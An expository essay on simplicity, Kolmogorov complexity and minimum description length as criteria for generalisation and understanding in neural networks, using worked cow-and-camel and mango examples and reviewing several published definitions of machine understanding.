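# Simplicity and Occam's razor as criteria for generalisation and understanding in neural networks

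## Hypotheses, test accuracy and complexity

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, the simpler of two hypotheses is better. The principle applies to neural networks, which are computer programs with very many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network then computes a function from inputs to outputs, such as from photographs to the names of animals, and this function is its hypothesis, $h$. Some researchers and philosophers propose that a network understands its task when its hypothesis is the least complex of those that also work on new cases.

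### Many functions fit the same examples

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square, and the shopper knows which of the mangoes already eaten were good. A hypothesis is any way of marking part of the square as "good". One hypothesis might divide the square with a straight line, another might use a wavy line, and a third might mark only a tiny island round each good mango eaten so far. These hypotheses can all agree about every mango already eaten and disagree about the next one.

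When there are only a few possible inputs, we can count the hypotheses that fit the examples. Suppose each input consists of four yes-or-no features, so there are 16 possible inputs, and the examples give one of two labels to each of ten of them. A function that matches those ten can still give either label to each of the other six, so $2^6 = 64$ hypotheses fit all ten examples. With continuous measurements, infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and developers have only limited control over which of them training will find.

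Curve fitting has the same problem. A polynomial of degree at most $n-1$ can pass exactly through any $n$ points with different horizontal positions. Grünwald writes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that a curve that fits a small set of points perfectly usually does very badly on new points from the same source, because it has fitted the random noise in the data as well as the trend, which statisticians call overfitting.

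The examples alone never determine which function a neural network learns. The network's design fixes which functions the weights can express, and the training procedure selects among those that fit the examples equally well. Usually nobody has written down this preference among functions, which is a by-product of adjusting the weights step by step to reduce errors.

### Test sets and true risk

To find out whether a hypothesis works beyond its examples, researchers split their data before they start. The network trains on one part, the training set. The other part, the test set, stays out of training altogether, and the share of it that the finished hypothesis gets right is its test accuracy. For $n$ test examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, the error rate is

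$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{n},$$

and test accuracy is $1 - \hat{R}(h)$.

The score matters as an estimate of something nobody can observe directly. Let $P$ be the source of the data, meaning the probability distribution from which inputs arrive together with their labels. The true risk of $h$ is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from $P$:

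$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the test error is a fair measure of the true risk. The test data must be independent of the model, so they must not have been used to train it. They must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. There must also be enough of them. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 95% will usually score within about 4.4 percentage points of that on 100 test examples, and within about 0.4 points on 10,000.

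Training error is no substitute for test error, even with many examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the hypothesis is already fixed by the time of the test, so counting its errors is ordinary averaging, like polling a sample of voters. But the hypothesis was chosen using the training set, so its error there is generally a biased estimate. For example, the mango map with its tiny islands makes no training errors.

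Of the three conditions, the assumption of a single source matters most. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and it often fails outside the laboratory. A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data, $P$, and the source of the data the network is later used on, $Q$. Performance on data from $Q$ is called out-of-distribution performance. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts into three kinds, which the mango stall can illustrate. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the link between input and label does not, as when the stall switches to a supplier whose mangoes are mostly greener. In label shift, the frequency of each label changes. For example, a bad season brings more bad mangoes, though good and bad ones look the same as before. In concept shift, the link between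 input and label changes, as when the stall starts selling a new variety that is ripe while still green, so the shopper's old rule is wrong about it.

The risk under the new source is, trivially, the old risk plus a difference:

$$R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + \big(R_Q(h) - R_P(h)\big).$$

A large enough test set drawn from $P$ can estimate the first term to any desired precision, but it does not by itself determine the bracketed term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that deployment often violates the single-source assumption, and that good performance carries over only if some definite relation connects the old conditions with the new. One example is a causal mechanism that stays the same while incidental features vary. More test data from $P$ will not show whether such a relation holds.

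### Two versions of Occam's razor

When several hypotheses fit the data and also pass the test, the traditional way to choose between them is by simplicity. This principle, Occam's razor, is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, though its modern formulations have only a tenuous connection with him, according to the entry *Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry distinguishes two versions. According to the epistemic razor, it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories, other things being equal, usually on the ground that simpler theories are more likely to be true. The methodological razor is the principle that one should work with the simpler theory, and it needs only a practical justification.

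*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives an argument from probability for the epistemic razor. A flexible model allows many possible observations, so it must spread its probability thinly over them. Suppose a narrow model allows ten outcomes and a flexible one allows a thousand, each treating its outcomes as equally likely. If both models allow the outcome that occurs, the narrow model gave it a probability of 1/10 and the flexible one 1/1000, so the observation favours the narrow model by a hundred to one.

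That is a good argument for comparing families of hypotheses, but it helps much less with comparing single functions. If two fully specified hypotheses both give the correct label on every example, they make the data equally probable, however long or short their descriptions. Only their prior plausibility can then separate them, so anyone who wants to favour the shorter one has to build that preference into the prior. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) more bluntly finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines simplicity.

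Occam's razor is still useful as a method. A short hypothesis is easier to read, check and run. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, also argue that it is wise to prefer simple models while the sample is small, even if a very complicated process generated the data. A dozen noisy points from an intricate curve contain too little information to determine the curve's details, so an attempt to fit those details mostly fits noise. A straight line may well predict better, although it is false. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat the razor as an effective strategy, and distinguish it sharply from a belief that the truth has a short description. There are also theorems about when a preference for simplicity helps, but they need more care than a summary allows.

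One can therefore accept the methodological razor and reject the epistemic one. If only the methodological razor holds, a neural network's short hypothesis is convenient, but its shortness is no evidence that it will be right on untested inputs.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Philosophers distinguish how many kinds of things a theory postulates from how concisely it is stated. For a function from inputs to outputs, conciseness is easier to measure, and the standard unit is the bit.

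Grünwald's example uses three strings of zeros and ones, each 10,000 bits long. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program can print it with a loop, using fewer than fifty characters, or under 400 bits at eight bits a character. The second records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The third falls between these two, with about four zeros for every one but no other pattern. This imbalance is a statistical regularity, and a good code can use it to compress the string to roughly 7,200 bits.

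The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It depends on the chosen programming language, and it extends to a hypothesis $h$ as the length of the shortest program that computes $h$. Most strings are not simple in this sense, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Grünwald and Vitányi give a counting argument that fewer than one in a thousand strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

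No program can compute $K$. Suppose one could. We could then use it to write a second program that takes a number $m$, goes through all strings in order, and prints the first whose complexity is at least $m$. This second program has some fixed length $c$, and writing down $m$ for it takes at most about $2\log_2 m$ bits, so the string it prints has a description of at most about $2\log_2 m + c$ bits. If $c$ is 1,000 and $m$ is a million, that description is about 1,040 bits long, but the string's shortest description must be at least a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

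Any ordinary compression program, such as one that makes zip files, can still provide an upper limit. The true complexity is at most the length of the compressed description plus the fixed length of the decompressor. In general, there is no way to know whether a much shorter description exists.

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives up the ideal and keeps the idea. One fixes a workable code in advance and measures lengths in that. In its two-part form, applied to labelled examples, the principle selects the hypothesis that minimises

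$$L(h) + L(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n, h).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, which is its complexity $C(h)$ in the chosen code. The second is the number of bits needed to specify the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the hypothesis. The second term is small if the hypothesis predicts nearly all the labels correctly, because only its mistakes need to be specified.

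An invented example of 1,000 mangoes, 300 of them bad, illustrates the two terms. Listing the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. We could instead send a hypothesis, the number of errors it makes (10 bits), and which mangoes it gets wrong. The description lengths of the hypotheses below are made up, but we calculate the number of bits needed to identify the errors from the number of ways to choose that many mangoes out of 1,000.

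| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Errors | Bits for the labels, given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All are good" | 1 | 300 | 886 | 887 |
| A straight line | 40 | 20 | 148 | 188 |
| A wavy border | 600 | 0 | 10 | 610 |

The straight line gives the shortest total description, although it is neither the shortest hypothesis nor the most accurate. If the hypothesis gives probabilities instead of single labels, as most networks do, encoding each correct label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to that label. This is one bit for a coin-flip guess, almost nothing for a confident correct answer, and many bits for a confident mistake.

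Choosing the code for hypotheses is the step that needs the most care, because a hypothesis that is long in one code can be short in another. Grünwald warns that without some further principle, the procedure could become arbitrary.

### The cow on the beach

A hypothesis can be short and accurate on the test set and still be a poor guide. Bell and Wang retell a well-known case in which a network learns to distinguish cows from camels in photographs. People mostly photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so background colour predicts the animal fairly well. A network that relies on it tends to label a cow on yellow sand as a camel.

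The link between green backgrounds and cows is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training source but not under the conditions one cares about. A hypothesis that scores well on ordinary test data by using such a correlation is a shortcut. Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious", even if it is reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide, whose range rises and falls with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but someone could predict the tides fairly well from moonlight. In machine learning, the complaint is usually about reliability. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call such correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data shift. In this sense, a correlation is spurious relative to a purpose,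 and a program that will only ever sort pictures of cows in pastures and camels in deserts can use the background with little risk.

Splitting the data does not help much here. Test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs and show the same pastures and deserts, so accuracy stays high. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes this of such test sets in general. A network that uses the animal's shape may get the same score as one that uses the colour of the ground. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that, when their three conditions hold, a score measures expected error on that particular learning problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which must be stated and defended. The claim that a network understands its task is a much larger conclusion, so a good score is not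 enough to support it.

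## Defining understanding as the simplest hypothesis that generalises

If a high score is not enough for understanding, one remedy is to add a second requirement, simplicity. On this proposal, a network understands its task when its hypothesis is the shortest of those that are accurate enough on new data. As a formula,

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} C(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - R_P(h) \geq \tau.$$

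Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate hypotheses and $C(h)$ is the length of $h$ in bits. $R_P(h)$ is the true risk of $h$, so $1 - R_P(h)$ is its accuracy on new data from the source $P$. The generalisation threshold $\tau$ is the lowest accuracy that counts as generalising. The formula selects the shortest hypothesis whose accuracy is at least $\tau$.

This definition is a common form of several proposals, not a quotation from any one of them. Some proposals ask for the simplest hypothesis but set no threshold for generalisation. One requires perfect generalisation but doesn't require the hypothesis to be the simplest. The closest match measures the length of something other than the network's hypothesis.

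### Three ways to sort animal pictures

To illustrate the formula, suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, which are equally common, from 1,000 labelled photographs. There are only three candidate hypotheses. The background rule uses the colour of the ground, and the shape rule uses the animal's outline. The third is a lookup table that stores a 59-bit fingerprint and a one-bit label for each training photograph, and answers "cow" for any other photograph.

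| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 20 | 95% |
| Shape rule | 200 | 99% |
| Table of the training set | 60,000 | 50% |

With $\tau$ at 90%, the table fails and the other two pass. The formula selects the background rule because 20 is less than 200. The shape rule's accuracy is four percentage points higher, but this does not affect the choice because both rules pass the threshold. A threshold above 95% would reverse the result.

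Real data sets have the same structure. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes one in which the label correlates with whether the background contains water, which gives a classifier an easy shortcut.

### What goes wrong without each part

The formula has four parts: the candidates, the generalisation condition, the complexity measure and the choice of the minimum.

Unless the definition states which hypotheses are candidates, the simplest one that generalises may be a function that the network cannot compute. A short program can determine whether a whole number is even by checking its last digit. But Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, prove that no standard feed-forward network can do this for every whole number. Such a network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, with no loops, and here it receives the number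 as a single quantity. The functions it can express divide the number line into finitely many intervals, so beyond some point it must give the same answer for every number, even though even and odd numbers keep alternating. A network with a loop can distinguish even from odd by counting down to zero and flipping a marker at each step.

Training may also fail to find a function that the weights could express. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) notes that a learning algorithm may be unable, for computational reasons, to find a relatively simple model that explains the data well. Anyone who uses the formula has to decide whether $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function the network could compute or only those its training could find.

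Without the generalisation condition, the shortest hypothesis is to answer "cow" every time, which takes about one bit. Requiring accuracy on the training set alone would exclude that answer but allow hypotheses that fit noise. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recalls a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted random labels perfectly. If coin tosses decided the labels of the 1,000 animal pictures, the shortest hypothesis that fits them all would probably take about 1,000 bits, and a network that had found it would count as understanding the coin tosses. Requiring accuracy on new data removes the problem, because no hypothesis can be expected to get more than half of the future tosses right. No candidate reaches 90%, so there is no $h^*$. This seems right, and Achille and Soatto likewise hold that there is nothing to understand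 in a truly random sequence.

The complexity measure matters because a different code could reverse the result, for instance by giving the shape rule a one-bit name and spelling out the background rule in 300 bits. Counting weights instead of bits is also unreliable. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a single weight with enough digits could, in principle, hold an entire body of text.

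The requirement that the hypothesis be the simplest is the hardest part of the definition to justify. Without it, any sufficiently accurate hypothesis would count as understanding, including an enormous lookup table. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible pictures made of 100 black or white dots. A table with the correct label for each would never make a mistake, but few people would say that a machine consulting it understood animals. Freeborn treats memorisation as a limiting case that falls short of understanding, because its description grows with the number of examples instead of with the complexity of the pattern. Doubling the training set to 2,000 pictures would double the table in the invented example to 120,000 bits but leave the two rules unchanged.

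However, this argument only supports a limit on length. A ceiling of 1,000 bits would exclude the lookup table and keep both rules. Requiring the shortest hypothesis also excludes the shape rule, and the argument about lookup tables doesn't explain why a 20-bit rule should show more understanding than a 200-bit one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a milder, methodological razor that applies only when two models generalise equally well. That razor would not favour the background rule, because the two rules do not generalise equally well (95% and 99%).

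### Chaitin's thesis that comprehension is compression

The link between understanding and brevity long predates neural networks. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, traces it to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular. A law has to be shorter than the observations it explains. If a rule could be as long as the observations it covers, every set of observations would follow some rule, and calling them lawful would be meaningless.

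Chaitin, one of the three originators of Kolmogorov complexity, argues that comprehension is compression. He treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. He calls a program "elegant" if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output, so the best theory of a fixed set of data is an elegant program.

Chaitin's criterion also selects a minimum, but it has no threshold and applies to fixed data instead of new data. The program must reproduce every observation, including exceptions. Suppose that a program receives the 1,000 training pictures and has to print their labels, and that the two rules make errors at the same rate as on new pictures. The background rule then needs a list of its 50 errors. In the code used earlier for the mangoes, this list takes 292 bits, which brings the total with the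 rule itself to 312. The shape rule makes 10 errors, which take 88 bits to list, for a total of 288. Chaitin's criterion therefore favours the shape rule, whereas the formula with $\tau$ at 90% favours the background rule.

The thesis treats the choice of programming language as unimportant, which Chaitin calls debatable. Chaitin acknowledges that it also ignores running time, so an elegant program might take an astronomically long time to finish, and that the emphasis on simplicity may reflect the human mind more than the universe. The title of a later paper, *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* (2019), reverses the slogan. The order matters because compression could be necessary for comprehension without being sufficient, as Freeborn argues.

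### Achille and Soatto: settling on an encoding

Achille and Soatto's definition of understanding has no minimum at all. They start from a concept, written $\omega$, that gives rise to a stream of observations. Their word for the infinite set of all the data that the concept could produce is its efflux. An encoding of the concept, in its simplest form, is a program that halts on every input and answers 1 for exactly those inputs that belong to the efflux. A learner $F$ is a function that takes the first $t$ observations, $o^t(\omega)$, and returns a program. The learner understands $\omega$ if there is some step $T$ such that

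$$F(o^t(\omega)) = p_\omega \quad \text{for all } t \geq T,$$

where $p_\omega$ is an encoding of $\omega$. In other words, after finitely many observations the learner settles on a program that is right about everything the concept could ever produce, and it never changes its answer again. Their example is the number π. A learner that has seen enough of its digits may settle on a finite program for all of them.

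This is far stricter than a 90% threshold. A rule that is right on 99% of new pictures is not an encoding of "cow", so neither of the two rules for animal pictures would count as understanding. But the length of $p_\omega$ makes no difference, so a correct program padded with a million lines that do nothing is as good as one without them.

Achille and Soatto bring in simplicity only when they ask how a learner could come to understand a concept. They use a procedure, published by E. Mark Gold in 1967, that lists all possible encodings in a fixed order and always guesses the first one that agrees with the observations so far. If such a list exists and the data can eventually distinguish any two concepts, this learner comes to understand every concept on the list. When the list runs from short programs to long ones, the procedure is a literal form of Occam's razor. But the proof works for any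 order, because observations eventually refute every wrong program listed before the right one, so the theorem gives no special support to short programs.

Finding the right hypothesis also depends on having counterexamples. Suppose a learner has to work out a set of numbers but sees only members of the set, such as 6, 12 and 18. The hypothesis "every whole number" fits these as well as "multiples of six" does, and no further multiple of six will refute it. If "every whole number" comes first in its list of hypotheses, the learner will keep this simple but wrong hypothesis however much data it sees. Achille and Soatto show that reordering the list does not solve this in general, because there are infinitely many sets of multiples and some must come after "every whole number".

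Real networks do not search through lists of programs, and Gold's procedure would need impossible amounts of time and memory. Achille and Soatto approximate ordinary training as a process that minimises

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) - T\,S(w),$$

where $L_{\mathcal{D}}(w)$ is the error on the training data with weights $w$, $-S(w)$ is the complexity of the learned solution, and $T$ now stands for the amount of random noise in training. Complexity therefore acts as a cost. A network may have to store a good deal of information about a concept before its errors start to fall, and with too little noise it tends to memorise single examples instead. Their account of this is qualitative, and it describes how networks learn. It does not make low complexity part of what understanding is.

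### Zhang and Liu: the shortest code within a tolerance

*A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) comes closest to defining understanding as the simplest hypothesis that generalises. Its slogan is "to understand is to compress", and it applies this idea to a type of network that Zhang and Liu designed, the Spectrum VAE. An encoder turns each input, such as a picture, into a short list of numbers, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the input from that list. Any number below a set level $a$ becomes zero, and any number above a second level $b$ becomes $b$. Zhang and Liu call the set of nonzero positions a spiking pattern. For example, one group of pictures might always use positions 2 and 3 of the list, and another group positions 2 and 9.

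Their first definition sets the thresholds. A Spectrum VAE is compatible with a source of data if it meets these conditions:

- It has trained on at least $\Gamma_1$ examples and rebuilds every one of them with an error no greater than a fixed tolerance.
- Its "dominant ratio" is at least $\Gamma_2$. This is the number of training examples divided by the number one would have to draw at random to see every spiking pattern with some chosen probability.

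In Zhang and Liu's illustration, 10,000 examples fall equally into two patterns. Eight random draws are enough for a 99% chance of seeing both, so the ratio of examples to draws is 10,000/8, or 1,250. A ratio that high means many examples share few patterns, which Zhang and Liu take as a sign that the encoder is grouping the examples rather than storing them one by one.

The second definition takes a minimum over the compatible networks. For each spiking pattern $\mathcal{P}_m$, let $|\mathcal{P}_m|$ be the smallest number of distinct codes that can stand in for all the lists with that pattern without moving the rebuilt input by more than the tolerance. With $M$ patterns, the description length of the network is

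$$\log_2\big(|\mathcal{P}_1| + \dots + |\mathcal{P}_M|\big).$$

For example, if two patterns need 100 and 156 codes, there are 256 codes in total, and picking one takes 8 bits. The minimum description length is the lowest value any compatible network can reach, and a network that reaches it is optimal.

Zhang and Liu's definition therefore has a set of candidates, a condition with thresholds, a measure in bits and a minimum, but each differs from its counterpart in the formula. The tolerance concerns rebuilding inputs, whereas the formula concerns correct labels. Zhang and Liu impose both conditions on training examples and explicitly assume that the results will carry over to new examples from the same source. They count only the bits in the codes that pass from encoder to decoder, and leave out the encoder and decoder weights because, they argue, the weights' size becomes negligible next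 to the data the network will go on to process.

That last choice matters most for understanding. A network's hypothesis is in its weights, so a long, convoluted hypothesis can still have a short description in this sense. The dominant ratio offers some protection against plain memorisation, but it does not directly measure how complicated the encoder's rule is.

Zhang and Liu conclude that an optimal network will represent its data in a way that people can interpret. They reason that a network wastes codes if a pattern extends into regions without data, or if two patterns occupy the same region. They argue that the most efficient arrangement gives each pattern at most one class of data. They illustrate this with a drawing of two separate discs of points, and the paper contains no experiments. Even if the argument holds, a "class" here is a cluster of similar inputs. Photographs of cows and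 camels may well cluster by grass and sand rather than by animal, because the background usually fills more of the picture.

### Thresholds and sums

Researchers studying subjects other than understanding also minimise complexity under an accuracy condition. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (2017) defines an "Occam's razor property" for mappings that turn one kind of image into another. A mapping has the property if it is the least complex of those that approximately map the first collection of images onto the second. The LessWrong post *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning* considers how the complexity of a program that does a task with at most a given error changes as the permitted error varies. Information theorists call the result a rate-distortion curve. With only the three candidates for animal pictures, the curve is at 200 bits when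 the permitted error is between 1% and 5%, and drops to 20 bits at 5%. Choosing $\tau$ means choosing a point on this curve.

Most work in the minimum description length tradition minimises the two-part sum instead, and *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* applies this to training networks. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) proposes a similar objective for the mental models of people and other agents, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on model length. Its ultimate aim is a short description of future data, but it uses past data as a proxy because future data are not yet available.

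A sum and a threshold can select different hypotheses. The totals for 1,000 animal pictures were 312 bits with the background rule and 288 with the shape rule, so an unweighted sum selects the shape rule. With 500 pictures and the same error rates, the totals are about 169 and 247, so the sum selects the background rule. It also selects the background rule at 1,000 pictures if $\lambda$ is 2, which counts each bit of the hypothesis twice. The formula with $\tau$ at 90% selects the background rule in every case.

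The sum has an advantage as a method of learning, because more evidence can justify a more detailed hypothesis, but it is less attractive as a definition of understanding. A network that classifies animal pictures by shape would count as not understanding them if we judged it on 500 pictures and as understanding them if we judged it on 1,000, even though the network had not changed. The threshold avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose its value.

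### A standard for the network, or a description of it

So far the formula picks out a hypothesis, $h^*$, without mentioning any particular network. There are two quite different ways to connect them.

One use of $h^*$ is as a standard for understanding. A trained network that computes the function $h_N$ understands its task if $h_N$ is $h^*$, or to the degree that $C(h_N)$ is close to $C(h^*)$. Chaitin treats scientific theories this way, and Zhang and Liu want developers to train networks towards such a minimum. But with the threshold $\tau$ at 90%, a network that sorts the pictures by ground colour meets the standard, while one that sorts them by the animal's shape exceeds the minimum complexity by 180 bits. Anyone who rejects this result has to change the threshold, the complexity measure or the source of the new pictures, or stop using the minimum as the standard.

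Showing that a network misses this standard is also much easier than showing that it meets it. A single shorter hypothesis that is sufficiently accurate proves failure, while proving success requires ruling out every shorter hypothesis. This is feasible for a 20-bit rule in a simple code, where there are only about a million shorter descriptions to test, but for a 200-bit rule there are about $10^{60}$.

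If the code is a full programming language, there is also a limit in principle on proving that a program is the shortest. Call a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. Chaitin proves that a formal mathematical theory whose theorems are all true cannot be used to prove a program elegant if that program is much longer than the one needed to list the theorems. The argument resembles the earlier one that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If there were such a theorem, a routine could search the list for it and run the program it names. The theory and the routine together would then be a shorter program with the same output, so the named program would not be elegant.

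The other way to use the formula is to ascribe $h^*$ to the network. Researchers can rarely read a hypothesis off the weights, but they can see the network's answers and may suppose that it is following the simplest rule that would account for them. The LessWrong post *deep learning as program synthesis* similarly describes learning as the attempt to reconstruct the program behind a set of observations, using Occam's razor to choose among the programs that fit. Researchers who ascribe $h^*$ to a network are learners in this sense, with the network's answers as their observations.

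An ascription of understanding can be false. A network that gets 95% of the animal pictures right may use the background, or a crude version of the shape rule that happens to reach the same score. The inference is reasonable only if training tends to produce simple functions, which is an empirical question. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, another online post, observes that more of the functions that fit a training set generalise badly than well, yet trained networks typically find ones that generalise well. A preference for simple functions is one candidate explanation.

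A threshold is also a poor way to find out what a network computes. With $\tau$ at 90%, the formula would ascribe the background rule, which gets 95% of new pictures right, to a network that gets 99% right, even though that network cannot be following the rule. A researcher should look for a hypothesis that matches the network's answers on each picture, including its mistakes. Seeing the network call a cow on sand a camel is more informative than knowing its overall score. Even then, Achille and Soatto argue, an outsider can never be certain that a learner has understood a concept, because any finite run of correct answers may be followed by a wrong one.

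Researchers should not both assume that accurate networks have found the simplest accurate hypothesis and judge them by whether they have, because that makes the proposal circular. Every network above the accuracy threshold would pass, and the simplicity requirement would add no information beyond the test score.

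## How well a hypothesis must generalise to count

The choice of threshold τ can change which hypothesis the definition selects. In the animal-picture example, the 20-bit background rule gets 95% of new pictures right and the 200-bit shape rule gets 99%. With τ at 90%, the definition selects the shorter background rule. With τ at 97%, only the shape rule passes, so a network that goes by the colour of the ground no longer counts as understanding the task. With τ at 99.5%, no candidate passes.

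The source of the new pictures matters just as much. Suppose the background rule is right whenever an animal stands on its usual ground, as 95% of the animals do. In a collection where only 80% do, the rule is right 80% of the time. If the shape rule keeps its accuracy there, the definition selects it even with τ at 90%. The definition does not determine which hypothesis a network has to find until someone fixes both τ and the source.

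### Choosing a threshold

The threshold τ should be higher than the score of the best answer that ignores the input. If 90% of the pictures show cows, answering "cow" every time scores 90%, and with τ at 90% this one-bit hypothesis would pass. Errors in the labels limit how high the threshold can be. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, even a rule that identifies every animal correctly will score only about 97%. *CLEAR* (2024), which tests whether language models understand diagrams of cause and effect, gives noisy data as one reason why no model can always be right, and concludes that a threshold for understanding is hard to determine.

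Between these limits, researchers often just pick a threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, requires a score above 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and above 80% on a test of common moral judgements.

The cost of mistakes can give a better reason for choosing a particular τ. Suppose that each animal sorted wrongly costs a farmer $100, and that having a person check a picture, without error, costs $4. Automatic sorting is then cheaper only if its error rate is below 4%, which puts τ at 96%. But this threshold measures whether the network is good enough for that farmer. Another farmer, whose mistakes cost less, could set τ at 90%. A network with an accuracy between 90% and 96% would then count as understanding cows by the second farmer's threshold but not by the first's.

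### What a test set can certify

Researchers have to judge from a test score whether a hypothesis reaches τ. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far luck is likely to distort the score. Let $A$ be the true accuracy and $\hat{A}$ the accuracy on $n$ independent test examples. In the two-sided form that *AutoSpec* (2024) gives,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{A} - A| \geq \varepsilon\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

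For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples this is $\sqrt{3.689/20{,}000}$, or about 0.0136, so the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is, so its margins are conservative. More specialised calculations give narrower margins for hypotheses that are nearly always right.

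To certify that a hypothesis passes, we only need to rule out a score that is too high by luck. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, uses the one-sided form of the inequality, which replaces $\ln 40$ with $\ln 20$ and reduces the margin at 10,000 examples to 1.2 points. A hypothesis must therefore score about 91.2% on 10,000 examples, or about 93.9% on 1,000, before we can certify a true accuracy of 90%. A hypothesis that scores 90.5% on either test may well be good enough, but that score is too low to certify it.

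The definition also requires comparing several hypotheses, and each extra one raises the chance that at least one scores well by luck. If researchers fix 20 hypotheses in advance and want 95% confidence that all 20 margins hold at once, they can allow each margin a 0.25% chance of failing. The two-sided margin at 10,000 examples then grows from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

These calculations fail if the examples are not independent. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that averages of dependent observations need not approach the true value. For instance, 10,000 frames from one video of one cow provide little more evidence than a single picture, because a network will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

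The guarantee also covers only examples from the same source as the test set, and even a careful attempt to reproduce that source can change the result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and copied the original selection and labelling procedure. One network fell from 93.5% on the old test set to 85.2% on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.5% to 86.7%. With τ at 90%, the network passes only on the old test set, and sampling error is too small to explain the difference.

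Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures, not to years of researchers tuning their networks to the old test set. The networks kept almost the same ranking, and a straight line fits their new scores against their old ones well. On that line, a network needs about 96.3% on the old test set to get 90% on the new one. This complicates any definition of generalisation that sets a minimum score, because absolute scores fell on the new pictures even though the ranking barely changed.

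### Ruling out ridiculous answers

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, whether a network takes a distant cow for a camel or for a teapot. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a definition that separates them. They represent a subject as a set of questions, each with a probability of coming up, and score every answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A person or machine understands the subject if both of these conditions hold:

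- Its average score is at least a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is no higher than a very low limit, such as 0.001.

A system may answer "I don't know", and the score for that answer depends on the question. It might be 0 for 1 + 1 but high for a problem that nobody has solved. The definition has no simplicity condition, so an enormous table of good answers would pass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept the pragmatist view that looking inside the system adds no useful evidence beyond its answers.

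Their passing grade plays the same role as τ, but the limit on ridiculous answers has no counterpart in the definition based on the simplest hypothesis. They set this limit above zero because people who understand a subject still occasionally lapse, and no finite test can distinguish a rate of zero from a tiny one. One way to choose the limit is to require a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. If the rate is $r$, this means $(1-r)^{100} \geq 0.95$, so $r$ can be at most about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

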